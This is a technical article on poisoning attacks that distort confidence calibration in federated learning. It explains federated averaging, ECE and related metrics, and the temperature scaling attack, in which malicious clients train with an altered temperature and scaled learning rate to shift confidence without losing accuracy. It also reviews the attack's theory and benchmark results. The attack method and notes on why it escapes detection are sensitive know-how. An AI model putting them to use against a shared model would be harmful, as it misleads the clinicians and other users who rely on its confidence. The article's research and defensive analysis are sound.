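# Poisoning attacks on confidence calibration in federated learning

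## Federated training, model confidence and the dispute over this attack

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates. Because the server never sees the data behind an update, a dishonest client can send one that damages the shared model. Most research on such poisoning deals with damage to the model's answers. A poisoning attack on confidence calibration makes the probabilities that come with the answers too high or too low, while leaving the answers about as accurate as before. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built for this purpose, and most of the direct evidence comes from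 that one preprint.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name federated learning together with an algorithm, federated averaging, that remains a common starting point. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers (its parameters). Every selected client k then makes several passes over its own nₖ examples, nudging the parameters to reduce the error, and ends up with its own altered copy, wₖ. The server averages these copies, giving each a weight in proportion to the data behind it:

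w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here n is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. The result becomes the global model for the next round.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When both networks started from the same parameters and trained on separate samples of 600 images, the average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on this shared starting point, so all clients in a round begin from the same global model.

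The formula also shows how far malicious clients can pull the result. Let ρ, the attacker share, be the fraction of the weight that these clients hold. The new global model is (1 − ρ) times the average honest copy plus ρ times the average malicious copy. Plain averaging therefore dilutes malicious updates but never removes them, however small ρ is.

### Phones, hospitals and what the server can see

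The largest plausible ρ depends on who the clients are. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device systems from cross-silo ones. In a cross-device system, the clients are between a million and ten billion phones or similar devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part at most once. Google's Gboard keyboard is the standard example. In a cross-silo system, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

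One hospital out of ten with equal data therefore holds a tenth of the weight throughout training, while one phone out of 1,000 holds a thousandth for a single round. Avent and colleagues similarly say that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact among institutions. Training across institutions, the more exposed setting, is also rarer. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects and describe adoption as still limited, while the best-known production systems run on phones and belong to technology companies.

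Data also differ from client to client. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples are effectively drawn at random from one common pool. In federated learning, data are almost never IID. Avent and colleagues list several reasons: some labels occur only in some places (kangaroos live in Australia or in zoos), the same label can look different (a parked car in winter may be under snow), and some clients hold far more data than others. Experimenters usually imitate non-IID data by dividing an existing dataset unevenly. Lee and colleagues use a Dirichlet split, a random division controlled by one number, α. The smaller α is, the more the clients differ.

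Non-IID data make honest updates point in different directions, so a malicious update is somewhat harder to detect. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *FedCal* that such data also harm calibration when there is no attacker, so a server can't treat odd confidence values as proof of tampering.

Often the server cannot see individual updates either, because an update can reveal information about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word. The paper proposes secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, with all arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed limit.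 Suppose two clients hold 5 and 8, the limit is 100 and their random number is 37. The server receives 42 (5 plus 37) and 71 (8 minus 37, wrapped around). Neither number reveals anything by itself, but they add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct total. The full protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the masking doesn't stop a client from submitting a poisoned one. Bonawitz and colleagues assume honest clients and a curious server. Avent and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes defence harder, because many schemes for robust aggregation (rules for combining updates that limit the influence of malicious clients) depend on comparing individual updates. The server also learns only the total number of examples, not how many each client claims to hold, so a client could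 overstate its nₖ to raise its own weight unless some further check prevents it.

### From raw scores to calibration

A classifier first computes one raw score per class for each input. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, p̂. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

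This arithmetic does not guarantee that such predictions are right 67 times in 100. Calibration is the extent to which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Peng and colleagues, if a cancer diagnosis model gives each of ten patients a 0.1 probability of having the disease, about one of them should have it.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size |Bₘ|:

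ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The absolute value discards the direction of the error. Lee and colleagues therefore also report a signed version (sECE), which keeps it:

sECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))

A negative sECE means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. Take ten predictions, five made with confidence 0.60 and five with confidence 0.90, and put the boundary between two bins at 0.75:

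| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. The sECE is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.30 = −0.05. The model is badly calibrated, but its sECE is close to zero because the two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

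This is a general property of sECE and not an accident of the example. Write aᵢ = 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The size of a bin times its accuracy is just the number of correct predictions in it, and its size times its mean confidence is the sum of the confidences in it. So the bin sizes cancel, the sum over bins becomes a sum over all predictions, and

sECE = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ = overall accuracy − mean confidence

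In the example this is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, as before. The calculation doesn't use the bins, and errors of opposite sign cancel. If the upper five predictions had a confidence of 0.80, the sECE would be exactly zero while the ECE would be 0.20. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of sECE, and the two are equal only when no two bins err in opposite directions. ECE has a milder form of the same weakness, since errors can still cancel inside a bin. If accuracy stays the same under this attack, any change in sECE reflects a change of the same size in mean confidence.

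Two other measures do without bins. Negative log-likelihood looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true class yᵢ of each example:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

The Brier score takes the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, where eᵢⱼ is 1 for the true class of example i and 0 for every other class:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)²

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is lowest (best) when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If the ten predictions above come from a task with two classes, the NLL (with natural logarithms) is 0.79 and the Brier score is 0.53. A model that always gave each class 0.5 would score better, at 0.69 and 0.50, even though its predictions carry no information about the answer. The ten predictions score worse because of the two wrong ones made at 0.90, which account for more than half of the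 NLL. Both scores also depend on accuracy, so a change in either does not by itself show a change in calibration.

### Temperature

The temperature, τ, is a positive number that divides the logits before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / τ)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes the ranking of the classes.

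Temperature is ordinarily applied after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in modern networks even as their error rates fell, and recommended temperature scaling as the simplest remedy and often the most effective. Practitioners choose the τ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples, then keep it fixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same single-parameter correction as a baseline and notes that it doesn't change classification accuracy. Raising τ lowers every confidence and lowering τ raises every one, so no temperature could correct the ten predictions above, where one bin needs higher confidence and the other needs lower.

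In Lee and colleagues' attack, malicious clients train with a temperature τ other than 1, and the global model then runs without that temperature.

### Why anyone would attack a probability

Distorted confidence is harmful mainly because many systems use a model's confidence, not just its predicted class, to decide what to do. A patient monitor can refer uncertain readings to a clinician, a classifier can decline to answer, and a vehicle can drive more cautiously when its perception system reports low confidence. Peng and colleagues describe a case without any threshold, in which a hospital uses the model's probability directly to weigh the risk of surgery against the risk of conservative treatment.

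Suppose a clinic reviews every prediction with a confidence below 0.75. In the table above, it would review five predictions, four of which are correct, and accept the other five, two of which are wrong. If an attacker raised all the confidences without changing the predictions, accuracy would stay at 70%, but the clinic would review fewer predictions, including fewer of the wrong ones. Lowering the confidences would also leave accuracy unchanged, but clinicians would spend more time confirming correct predictions.

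This sets the attack apart from older kinds of poisoning, which means deliberately interfering with training through the data or the updates. Avent and colleagues sort such attacks by aim. Some try to lower the model's overall accuracy, for instance by sending updates with the signs reversed. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs, such as by labeling green cars as birds, and behave normally elsewhere. The 15 poisoning attacks that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked in *SoK* all aim either to spoil training or to force wrong labels. Their taxonomy includes attackers who alter the learning rate or the loss function on their own clients, and the temperature attack belongs in that category by method. Its aim is different, since the attacker wants the predicted labels to stay the same.

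Unlike a backdoor, which stays hidden until an input triggers it, a shift in confidence affects ordinary predictions. Anyone who compares confidence with outcomes on enough representative, labelled examples therefore has a chance of detecting it.

### The attacker and the three views

From here on, the attacker is the one in Lee and colleagues' threat model. It fully controls its own clients: their data, their copy of the model, their learning rate and temperature, and whatever they send back. It cannot control the server's computations or honest clients, and it holds fewer than half of the participants. Since the server sends out the global model in every round, the attacker can also inspect the parameters whenever one of its clients takes part. These assumptions are standard in the field, but they are generous to the attacker because it starts with clients already under its control.

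Lee and colleagues argue that calibration is a separate target and that an attack on it is almost undetectable. Operators mostly watch accuracy and loss, which may not reveal the attack, and they rarely have the representative labelled data needed to check calibration. Lee and colleagues also argue that the usual defences, robust aggregation and correction after training, leave much of the distortion in place.

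More optimistically, the server may be able to recognise the attack or undo it, because confidence is measurable and temperature scaling takes little compute. Peng and colleagues also offer a way to recalibrate a federated model without a central validation set, but their method addresses miscalibration among honest clients and may not work with hostile ones.

People who hold the last view accept that the attack works but doubt that anyone could mount it at a sufficient scale. An attacker would need altered training software on a large enough share of the clients for enough rounds, and Lee and colleagues concede that on phones this may require rooting the devices or bypassing integrity checks. The objection is strongest when there are millions of clients and much weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where one compromised member may be a tenth of the system.

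## How malicious clients can shift confidence while accuracy holds

Attacks on confidence existed before they were applied to federated learning. In the earlier attacks, the attacker doesn't change the model but alters an input just before the model classifies it, usually by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers normally use these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, to make a model give wrong answers. An attack on confidence uses the same methods to change only the predicted probability, while the predicted label stays the same.

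### Altering inputs at prediction time

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which makes a model more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. For each image, the attacker computes which change in each pixel would raise the model's confidence. The attacker then shifts every pixel a small step in that direction if the model's answer is wrong, or in the opposite direction if it is right. To keep accuracy exactly the same, the attacker halves the step and tries again whenever a shift would change the predicted label, and leaves the image as it was after 15 failures.

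An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can compute these directions on stand-in models. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ResNet50, a common image classifier, using ten other ResNet50 networks and only the predicted labels from the target. Accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection stayed at 76.01%, but the error rate among the predictions that remain after rejecting the least confident ones, averaged over all rejection rates, rose from 7% to 46%. With full access to a different network, EfficientNetB0, they needed an even smaller change to the pixels to make almost all of the most confident fifth of its predictions wrong.

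Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that ACE is limited in practice because the attacker must know the true label of every image or have another model that predicts it well.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies four forms of attack, only one of which needs the true labels. All four discard any change that would alter the predicted label. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The model was 88.1% accurate before and after each attack.

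| Attack | Aim for each image | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | Bring the top class level with the runner-up | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | Push confidence to 1 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower confidence if the answer is right, raise it if wrong | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | Move confidence to a randomly drawn value | 0.558 | 0.514 |

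The overconfidence attack had a small effect only because the model was so accurate. If a model is right 88% of the time, raising every confidence to 100% creates a gap of only 12 points between average confidence and accuracy. The same limit applies to any attack that causes overconfidence, including the federated one, so these attacks can miscalibrate a less accurate model more.

Obadinma and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the ECE that the maximum miscalibration attack can cause. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. A predicted class has a confidence of at least 1/K, so the correct predictions contribute at most q(1 − 1/K) to the ECE. The wrong predictions, at a confidence of 1, contribute 1 − q. The maximum ECE is therefore 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for the model in the table. The attack reached only 0.606 because Obadinma and colleagues limited the number of attempts per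 image.

These attacks needed few queries to the model and were hard to detect. The underconfidence attack averaged 74 queries per image. A detector called SpectralDefense, which had perfectly separated ordinary adversarial examples from clean images on CIFAR-100, scored 70.5 out of 100 on the underconfidence attack and 52.3 on the overconfidence attack, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

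### Why a malicious client needs another method

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why such attacks don't carry over to federated learning. The attacker needs access to the model's internals or many queries to it, but a deployed system may round its outputs or limit requests. Small changes to an input often stop working after camera noise and image compression. A malicious client also can't control the inputs to other people's devices.

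An attacker can compute exact gradients locally from the parameters that one of its clients receives, so the point about access is weaker than it sounds. The client's copy of the model may be a few rounds old, but attacks sometimes work despite much larger differences between models. When Obadinma and colleagues computed their underconfidence attack on one type of network and used it on another, the victim's ECE rose from 0.051 to between 0.104 and 0.196, depending on the method.

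The main obstacle for an attacker is control over inputs, since a hospital that takes part in training doesn't handle the scans that another hospital will feed to the finished model. But it can influence the model itself, and a change there would affect every user without the attacker touching a single input. Attackers have also used training to manipulate uncertainty outside federated learning. Obadinma and colleagues describe earlier work by Zeng and colleagues (2023), who poisoned training data to make a model highly confident about chosen inputs unlike anything it had learned to classify. That attack targeted a few inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted to shift confidence across inputs in general.

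### Training at one temperature and deploying at another

In the temperature scaling attack, a malicious client trains on its own, correctly labelled data, like an honest client, but changes the training code in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature τ before each softmax, and it multiplies its learning rate η, which sets the length of each training step, by τ. The division by τ is used only in training, so the finished model runs at the ordinary temperature of 1.

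A task with two classes, A and B, is enough to show why this shifts confidence. Only the difference between the two logits matters there. Call it z. The probability of class A is then given by the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose one kind of input belongs to class A 90% of the time, and the current model gives it z = 2, a probability of 0.88. Training moves z in proportion to the gap between the fraction of A labels and the computed probability. For an honest client the gap is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so z rises a little. A malicious client that divides z by τ = 5 computes σ(2/5) = 0.60, so its gap is 0.30 and z rises much more. With τ = 0.2, the client computes σ(10), which is almost 1 and therefore above 0.90, so z falls.

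If the malicious client trained alone for long enough, z would settle where σ(z/τ) = 0.90. At τ = 5 this requires z = 11, and the deployed model, which uses σ(z), would then give class A a probability of 99.998%. At τ = 0.2 it requires z = 0.44, and the deployed probability would be 61%. So a temperature above 1 during training causes overconfidence and a temperature below 1 causes underconfidence, because training adjusts z to offset the division by τ and the deployed model uses that z without dividing. Temperature has the opposite effect when applied after training, where dividing by a larger τ lowers confidence.

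The same method has also been used to improve models. In *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models*, Dabre and Fujita (2020) tried to reduce overfitting on small training sets. They divided the logits by a temperature above 1 during training, multiplied the loss by the same number, and removed the temperature for translation. They explain that training makes the logits counter the smoothing, so the finished model gives sharper probabilities than one trained normally. Translation quality improved by up to 3.9 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. For small datasets, the best temperatures were mostly between 3 and 5, close to the values that Lee and colleagues use for overconfidence.

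Training at an unusual temperature need not damage a model's answers and can even improve them, which makes it more plausible that the attack can preserve accuracy. This also makes it harder to treat an unusual temperature as proof of malice. Lee and colleagues cite recent work, some of it their own, in which federated clients use temperature to improve training.

### Why the attacker scales the learning rate

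The second change, to the learning rate, keeps the malicious updates at an ordinary size. For one training example, the derivative of the tempered loss ℓ_τ with respect to logit zᵢ is

∂ℓ_τ/∂zᵢ = (1/τ) · (pᵢ(τ) − yᵢ)

where pᵢ(τ) is the probability of class i computed with temperature τ, and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The temperature appears twice. The factor 1/τ in front makes every step five times shorter at τ = 5 and five times longer at τ = 0.2. Multiplying the learning rate by τ cancels this factor. What remains is pᵢ(τ) − yᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. It has the same form as an honest client's error but uses a different probability.

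*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) studied training at different temperatures, without considering attackers. In its tests on image classifiers, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the temperature, so the attacker's setting is close to what a competent engineer would choose at that temperature. The experiments also help explain why accuracy can hold. With suitable tuning, models performed well at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and the best temperature was often far from 1.

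Their theory shows, however, that scaling by τ doesn't make the two kinds of training equivalent. For the tempered logits z/τ in one network to change as fast early in training as the ordinary logits in the other, the learning rate must grow with τ². One factor of τ offsets the 1/τ in the formula above, and the other offsets the division of the logits by τ. Even then, the two networks' raw logits differ by a factor of τ.

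The cancellation also depends on the optimizer. It works for plain stochastic gradient descent, where halving the gradient halves the step. Adam and its variants divide each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which already largely removes the factor 1/τ, so multiplying the learning rate by τ would make the steps too long or too short. Lee and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their main benchmarks but AdamW in some of their case studies, and the argument for coupling the learning rate to τ doesn't cover the case studies that used AdamW.

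Lee and colleagues tested the coupling directly for plain gradient descent by training a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, at τ = 0.2 and τ = 5. The malicious update kept nearly the same direction as an honest one over many local steps when the coupling was used, but the two diverged without it, more so at τ = 0.2.

Even with coupling, the attacker can't raise the temperature indefinitely without reducing accuracy. When Lee and colleagues raised τ and kept η/τ fixed, the model became steadily more overconfident, but accuracy began to fall noticeably at a τ of about 10. At very high temperatures, the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes regardless of the logits, so the gradient contains little information about which examples the model already handles well. Dabre and Fujita found a similar limit in translation, where quality always fell at temperatures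 above 10.

### A two-class model of the mixture

A real server averages malicious clients' updates with honest ones, which pull confidence back towards its proper value. A simple model of this averaging gives a rough idea of where confidence settles. The model doesn't come from Lee and colleagues or any other published work, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

In the two-class task, suppose again that each kind of input has its own logit z, which training can change without affecting other inputs. For a given kind of input, the true probability of class A is P. All clients have the same kind of data. Malicious clients hold a share ρ of the aggregation weight and use a temperature τ with the coupled learning rate. Training takes small steps and continues until z stops changing.

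Honest clients push z upwards by an amount proportional to P − σ(z). For malicious clients the amount is proportional to τ · (1/τ) · (P − σ(z/τ)), which is just P − σ(z/τ). Training stops when the weighted sum of the two is zero:

(1 − ρ)(P − σ(z)) + ρ(P − σ(z/τ)) = 0

Rearranging gives

(1 − ρ) σ(z) + ρ σ(z/τ) = P

The deployed model gives class A the probability σ(z). With no attackers the equation reduces to σ(z) = P, which is perfect calibration. With ρ = 0.25, about the share in the main experiments by Lee and colleagues, solving it numerically gives these values:

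| True probability | Model's probability, attack with τ = 5 | Model's probability, attack with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 55.3% |
| 70% | 74.9% | 62.4% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 93.3% |

The overconfidence attack does the most harm near the top of the confidence scale. Predictions that are wrong one time in ten get a confidence that implies one error in forty, and those that are wrong one time in twenty get a confidence that implies fewer than one in a thousand.

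The direction of the shift depends on whether τ is above or below 1. In the equation, P is a weighted average of σ(z) and σ(z/τ). If τ is above 1, z/τ is closer to zero than z, which puts σ(z/τ) closer to one half than σ(z). Since P lies between the two, σ(z) must be further from one half than P is. If τ is below 1, σ(z) must be closer to one half than P is.

The attack doesn't change the predicted class. The left side of the equation grows with z and equals one half when z = 0, so z is positive whenever P is above one half and negative whenever P is below it. The same reasoning works for any number of classes, because a class with a higher true probability always has a higher logit. Accuracy in the model is therefore the same with and without the attack, for every temperature and every attacker share below 1.

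The temperature attack also preserves the order of the inputs, at least with two classes, because an input with a higher true probability still gets a higher confidence. A user who keeps the most confident fifth of all predictions would therefore keep the same ones as before the attack. ACE, by contrast, is designed to put errors at the top of the ranking. The temperature attack does affect users who rely on a fixed threshold. If a clinic reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.85, an attack with τ = 5 would stop it from reviewing inputs on which the model is right only 80% of the time.

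In this model, the coupled learning rate makes the malicious updates look normal and also gives the overconfidence attack most of its strength. If malicious clients set the temperature to 5 but kept the honest learning rate, their steps would be a fifth as long, and a true 70% would become only 71%. For underconfidence, the coupled rate still hides the updates but weakens the attack. At τ = 0.2 and the honest learning rate, a true 70% would fall to about 56% instead of 62.4%, but the malicious steps could be up to five times their normal size.

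A more extreme temperature can't make up for a small share of attackers. For an input with a true probability of 70%, the model's probability approaches (0.70 − 0.125) / 0.75, or 76.7%, as τ grows and σ(z/τ) approaches one half. It is already 74.9% at τ = 5. As τ shrinks towards zero, the model's probability for the same input can't fall below 60%. High temperatures have a different effect only on inputs with a true probability above 87.5%, where the model's confidence climbs towards 100%.

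Real networks break most of these assumptions. Their parameters affect many inputs at once, so a shift in one logit moves others and can change some predicted labels. Training usually stops long before convergence, honest clients have different data, and the unattacked model is rarely calibrated. The two-class model can't reproduce the accuracy loss at temperatures around 10, for example. It does explain the direction of the confidence shift and why labels can survive it, but the size of the shift on a real task has to be measured. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, accuracy mostly changed by no more than one or two percentage points.

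### The convergence theorem and its limits

Lee and colleagues also offer a theorem as a foundation for the attack. Its subject is F, the ordinary loss at temperature 1, averaged over all clients. The gradient of F is the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter, and it is zero at a minimum. The theorem puts an upper bound on how large this gradient remains during training, under four assumptions:

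- The gradient of each client's loss changes smoothly, by at most L times the distance that the parameters move.
- The gradient from a small batch of examples is right on average, and its variance is at most s².
- The gradients of different clients differ from the overall gradient by a limited amount, at most Γ² on average when squared.
- All clients, honest or malicious, have the same ratio β = η/τ.

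With T rounds, M clients in each round and E local steps per client, the bound is

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F₀ − F*) / (βET) + βLs²/M + β²L²E²Γ²

The first term depends on how far the starting loss F₀ is above the lowest possible loss F*, and it shrinks as training continues. The second comes from the randomness of small batches and shrinks when more clients take part. The third, called client drift, arises because clients have different data, so their models move in different directions between averaging steps, and more rounds don't reduce it. Honest federated training has a bound of the same form, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the attack can distort confidence while training still looks benign.

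The proof makes two minor errors in its treatment of curvature. One is the claim that the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, the covariance of the softmax probabilities, has a norm of at most 1/4. The correct maximum is 1/2, which doubles a constant in the proof and changes nothing else. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this bound for the case where two classes each have probability 1/2, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) establishes it more generally. For two equally likely classes, the matrix has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so its largest eigenvalue is 1/2.

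The other slip is Lee and colleagues' claim that curvature falls with 1/τ² as the temperature τ rises. Their derivation also contains a term that falls only with 1/τ, which is slower at high temperatures. Their result still holds if τ stays within a fixed range, as it would in any practical attack.

A more important problem is that Lee and colleagues treat the gradient of the tempered loss as the ordinary gradient divided by τ. The coupled learning rate then cancels τ. If this were exact, a malicious client would take the same step as an honest one, and the attack would change neither the model nor its confidence. The exact formula has pᵢ(τ) where the ordinary gradient has pᵢ, and the attack depends entirely on the difference between these two probabilities.

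The approximation is good when all logits are nearly equal, as in an untrained network, because the softmax then gives almost the same result at any temperature. It gets worse as the model learns to separate the classes. In the example above, with z = 2 and τ = 5, the two probabilities were 0.88 and 0.60.

The theorem fails in the two-class model. Every client has the same data and there is no random sampling, so s and Γ are both zero, and the bound falls towards zero as the rounds accumulate. But the gradient of the ordinary loss, σ(z) − P, settles at 0.749 − 0.700 = 0.049 when malicious clients hold a quarter of the weight, τ = 5 and the true probability is 70%. The bound is wrong exactly when the attack succeeds, because a model that minimised F would be calibrated.

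A modified version of the argument does hold. A malicious client that trains on the tempered loss with a learning rate of ητ takes the same steps as one that trains on τ times that loss with a learning rate of η. Training is therefore equivalent to all clients using the learning rate η on a mixed objective, to which honest clients contribute the ordinary loss and malicious clients contribute τ times the tempered loss. Under the usual theory of federated averaging, training should progress as stably as before, but towards a different model, the one that minimizes this mixture. In the two-class case, that minimum is the solution of the equation above.

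Training is also less certain to be stable when τ is small. The loss's main curvature scales with 1/τ², so multiplying the loss by τ leaves a curvature proportional to 1/τ. The malicious clients' objective is therefore flatter than the honest one at τ = 5, but it can be up to five times as sharp at τ = 0.2, which makes training more likely to overshoot. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that very small temperatures may make training unstable.

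Even a corrected theorem would not establish that the attack is undetectable, because its bound covers only the average progress of the global model. A server looking for attackers would examine individual updates or the model's confidence. The exact gradient gives some reason to expect that the attack leaves a trace. At each step, a malicious client's push on the logits differs from the honest push on the same data by η(p(τ) − p), and an attacker who shrinks this difference also weakens the effect on confidence. However, the server never sees what the same client would have sent honestly, so it has to distinguish this difference from those caused by non-IID data.

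## What the experiments measured and what harm they show

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on three image-classification tasks of increasing difficulty. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. For CIFAR-10 they used a standard convolutional network (CNN), and for CIFAR-100 a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 in the earlier attacks on inputs.

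Lee and colleagues divided the training data among 50 clients, 13 of them malicious, using a Dirichlet split with α = 1.0. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, each trained for five steps, and the server combined their updates by plain federated averaging. They ran every test with five random seeds and averaged the results.

With only five clients per round, the attacker's influence varies a lot from round to round. On average 1.3 of the five are malicious, so about a fifth of rounds should include no malicious clients and about a tenth should have a malicious majority.

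### Accuracy and confidence on the benchmarks

The table gives results, in percent, for honest training (τ = 1) and for the strongest attack in each direction. The last column is mean confidence, which equals accuracy minus sECE.

| Task | τ | Accuracy | ECE | sECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.2 | 91.40 | 5.29 | +5.28 | 86.1 |
| | 1 | 91.57 | 3.11 | +3.06 | 88.5 |
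| | 5 | 91.09 | 5.02 | −5.01 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.2 | 68.27 | 7.72 | +7.72 | 60.6 |
| | 1 | 68.55 | 1.56 | −0.84 | 69.4 |
| | 5 | 67.63 | 13.46 | −13.43 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 35.41 | 11.62 | −2.93 | 38.3 |
| | 1 | 36.24 | 15.59 | −15.59 | 51.8 |
| | 5 | 37.57 | 38.19 | −38.18 | 75.8 |

The result is clearest on CIFAR-10, where honest training gave a model whose mean confidence almost matched its accuracy. Under the attack with τ = 5, accuracy fell by less than one point, roughly the normal variation between runs, while mean confidence rose by nearly 12 points. The two-class model predicts a smaller rise, because in that model this share of attackers can move a probability by at most about eight points. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised accuracy slightly, which fits Dabre and Fujita's finding that a high training temperature can improve a model.

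In their abstract, Lee and colleagues emphasise a 145% increase in ECE on CIFAR-100. Such percentages depend heavily on how well calibrated the honest model was. By the same calculation, ECE rose by 763% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on MNIST, although confidence changed most on CIFAR-100. ECE can also change much less than confidence does. On MNIST it rose by less than two points while mean confidence rose by almost eight, because the honest model was underconfident by three points and the attacked one overconfident by five.

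The CIFAR-100 figure is so large partly because the model was weak. Average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, so it could reach at most 62 points for this model and 9 for the MNIST model.

Overconfidence made the probabilities worse under the proper scoring rules. On CIFAR-100 at τ = 5, the NLL rose from 2.71 to 4.15 and the Brier score from 0.80 to 0.95. A model with no information, giving each of the 100 classes a probability of 1%, would score 4.61 and 0.99. The attacked model scored only a little better, even though it picked the right class more than a third of the time. Underconfidence did much less harm. On CIFAR-10 the NLL rose from 0.89 to 0.93 at τ = 0.2, compared with 1.12 at τ = 5, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

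### When the attack improves calibration

Some of the attacks improved calibration. On MNIST, τ = 2 reduced ECE from 3.11 to 0.85. On CIFAR-100, τ = 0.25 reduced ECE from 15.59 to 7.93, and NLL improved slightly, from 2.71 to 2.61.

In both cases the attack reduced an error the honest model already had. The MNIST model was underconfident and the attack raised its confidence, while the CIFAR-100 model was so overconfident that lowering its confidence helped. Lee and colleagues warn that the MNIST result isn't necessarily an improvement in reliability. NLL and the Brier score were unchanged on MNIST to two decimal places, but the fall in ECE does show that the gaps between confidence and accuracy within the bins shrank, because errors in different bins can't cancel in ECE.

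An attacker therefore needs to know which way the honest model errs. It can estimate this by running the global model on its own clients' labelled data, although non-IID data may make the estimate wrong. Even then, the attacker may be unable to push the model's error in one of the two directions. On CIFAR-100, no temperature down to 0.2 made the model underconfident on average. At 0.2, the sECE averaged −2.93 with a spread of 13.94 across the five seeds, so the direction of the error probably changed from run to run.

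Peng and colleagues found that honest federated models are often poorly calibrated. *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), which proposes a different training method, reports an ECE of about 10 points for ordinary federated averaging, not far below the 13.46 that the attack caused on CIFAR-10. The honest CIFAR-10 model in Lee and colleagues' tests was almost perfectly calibrated, which makes the attack's effect easier to see, but a deployed model may be less well calibrated before any attack.

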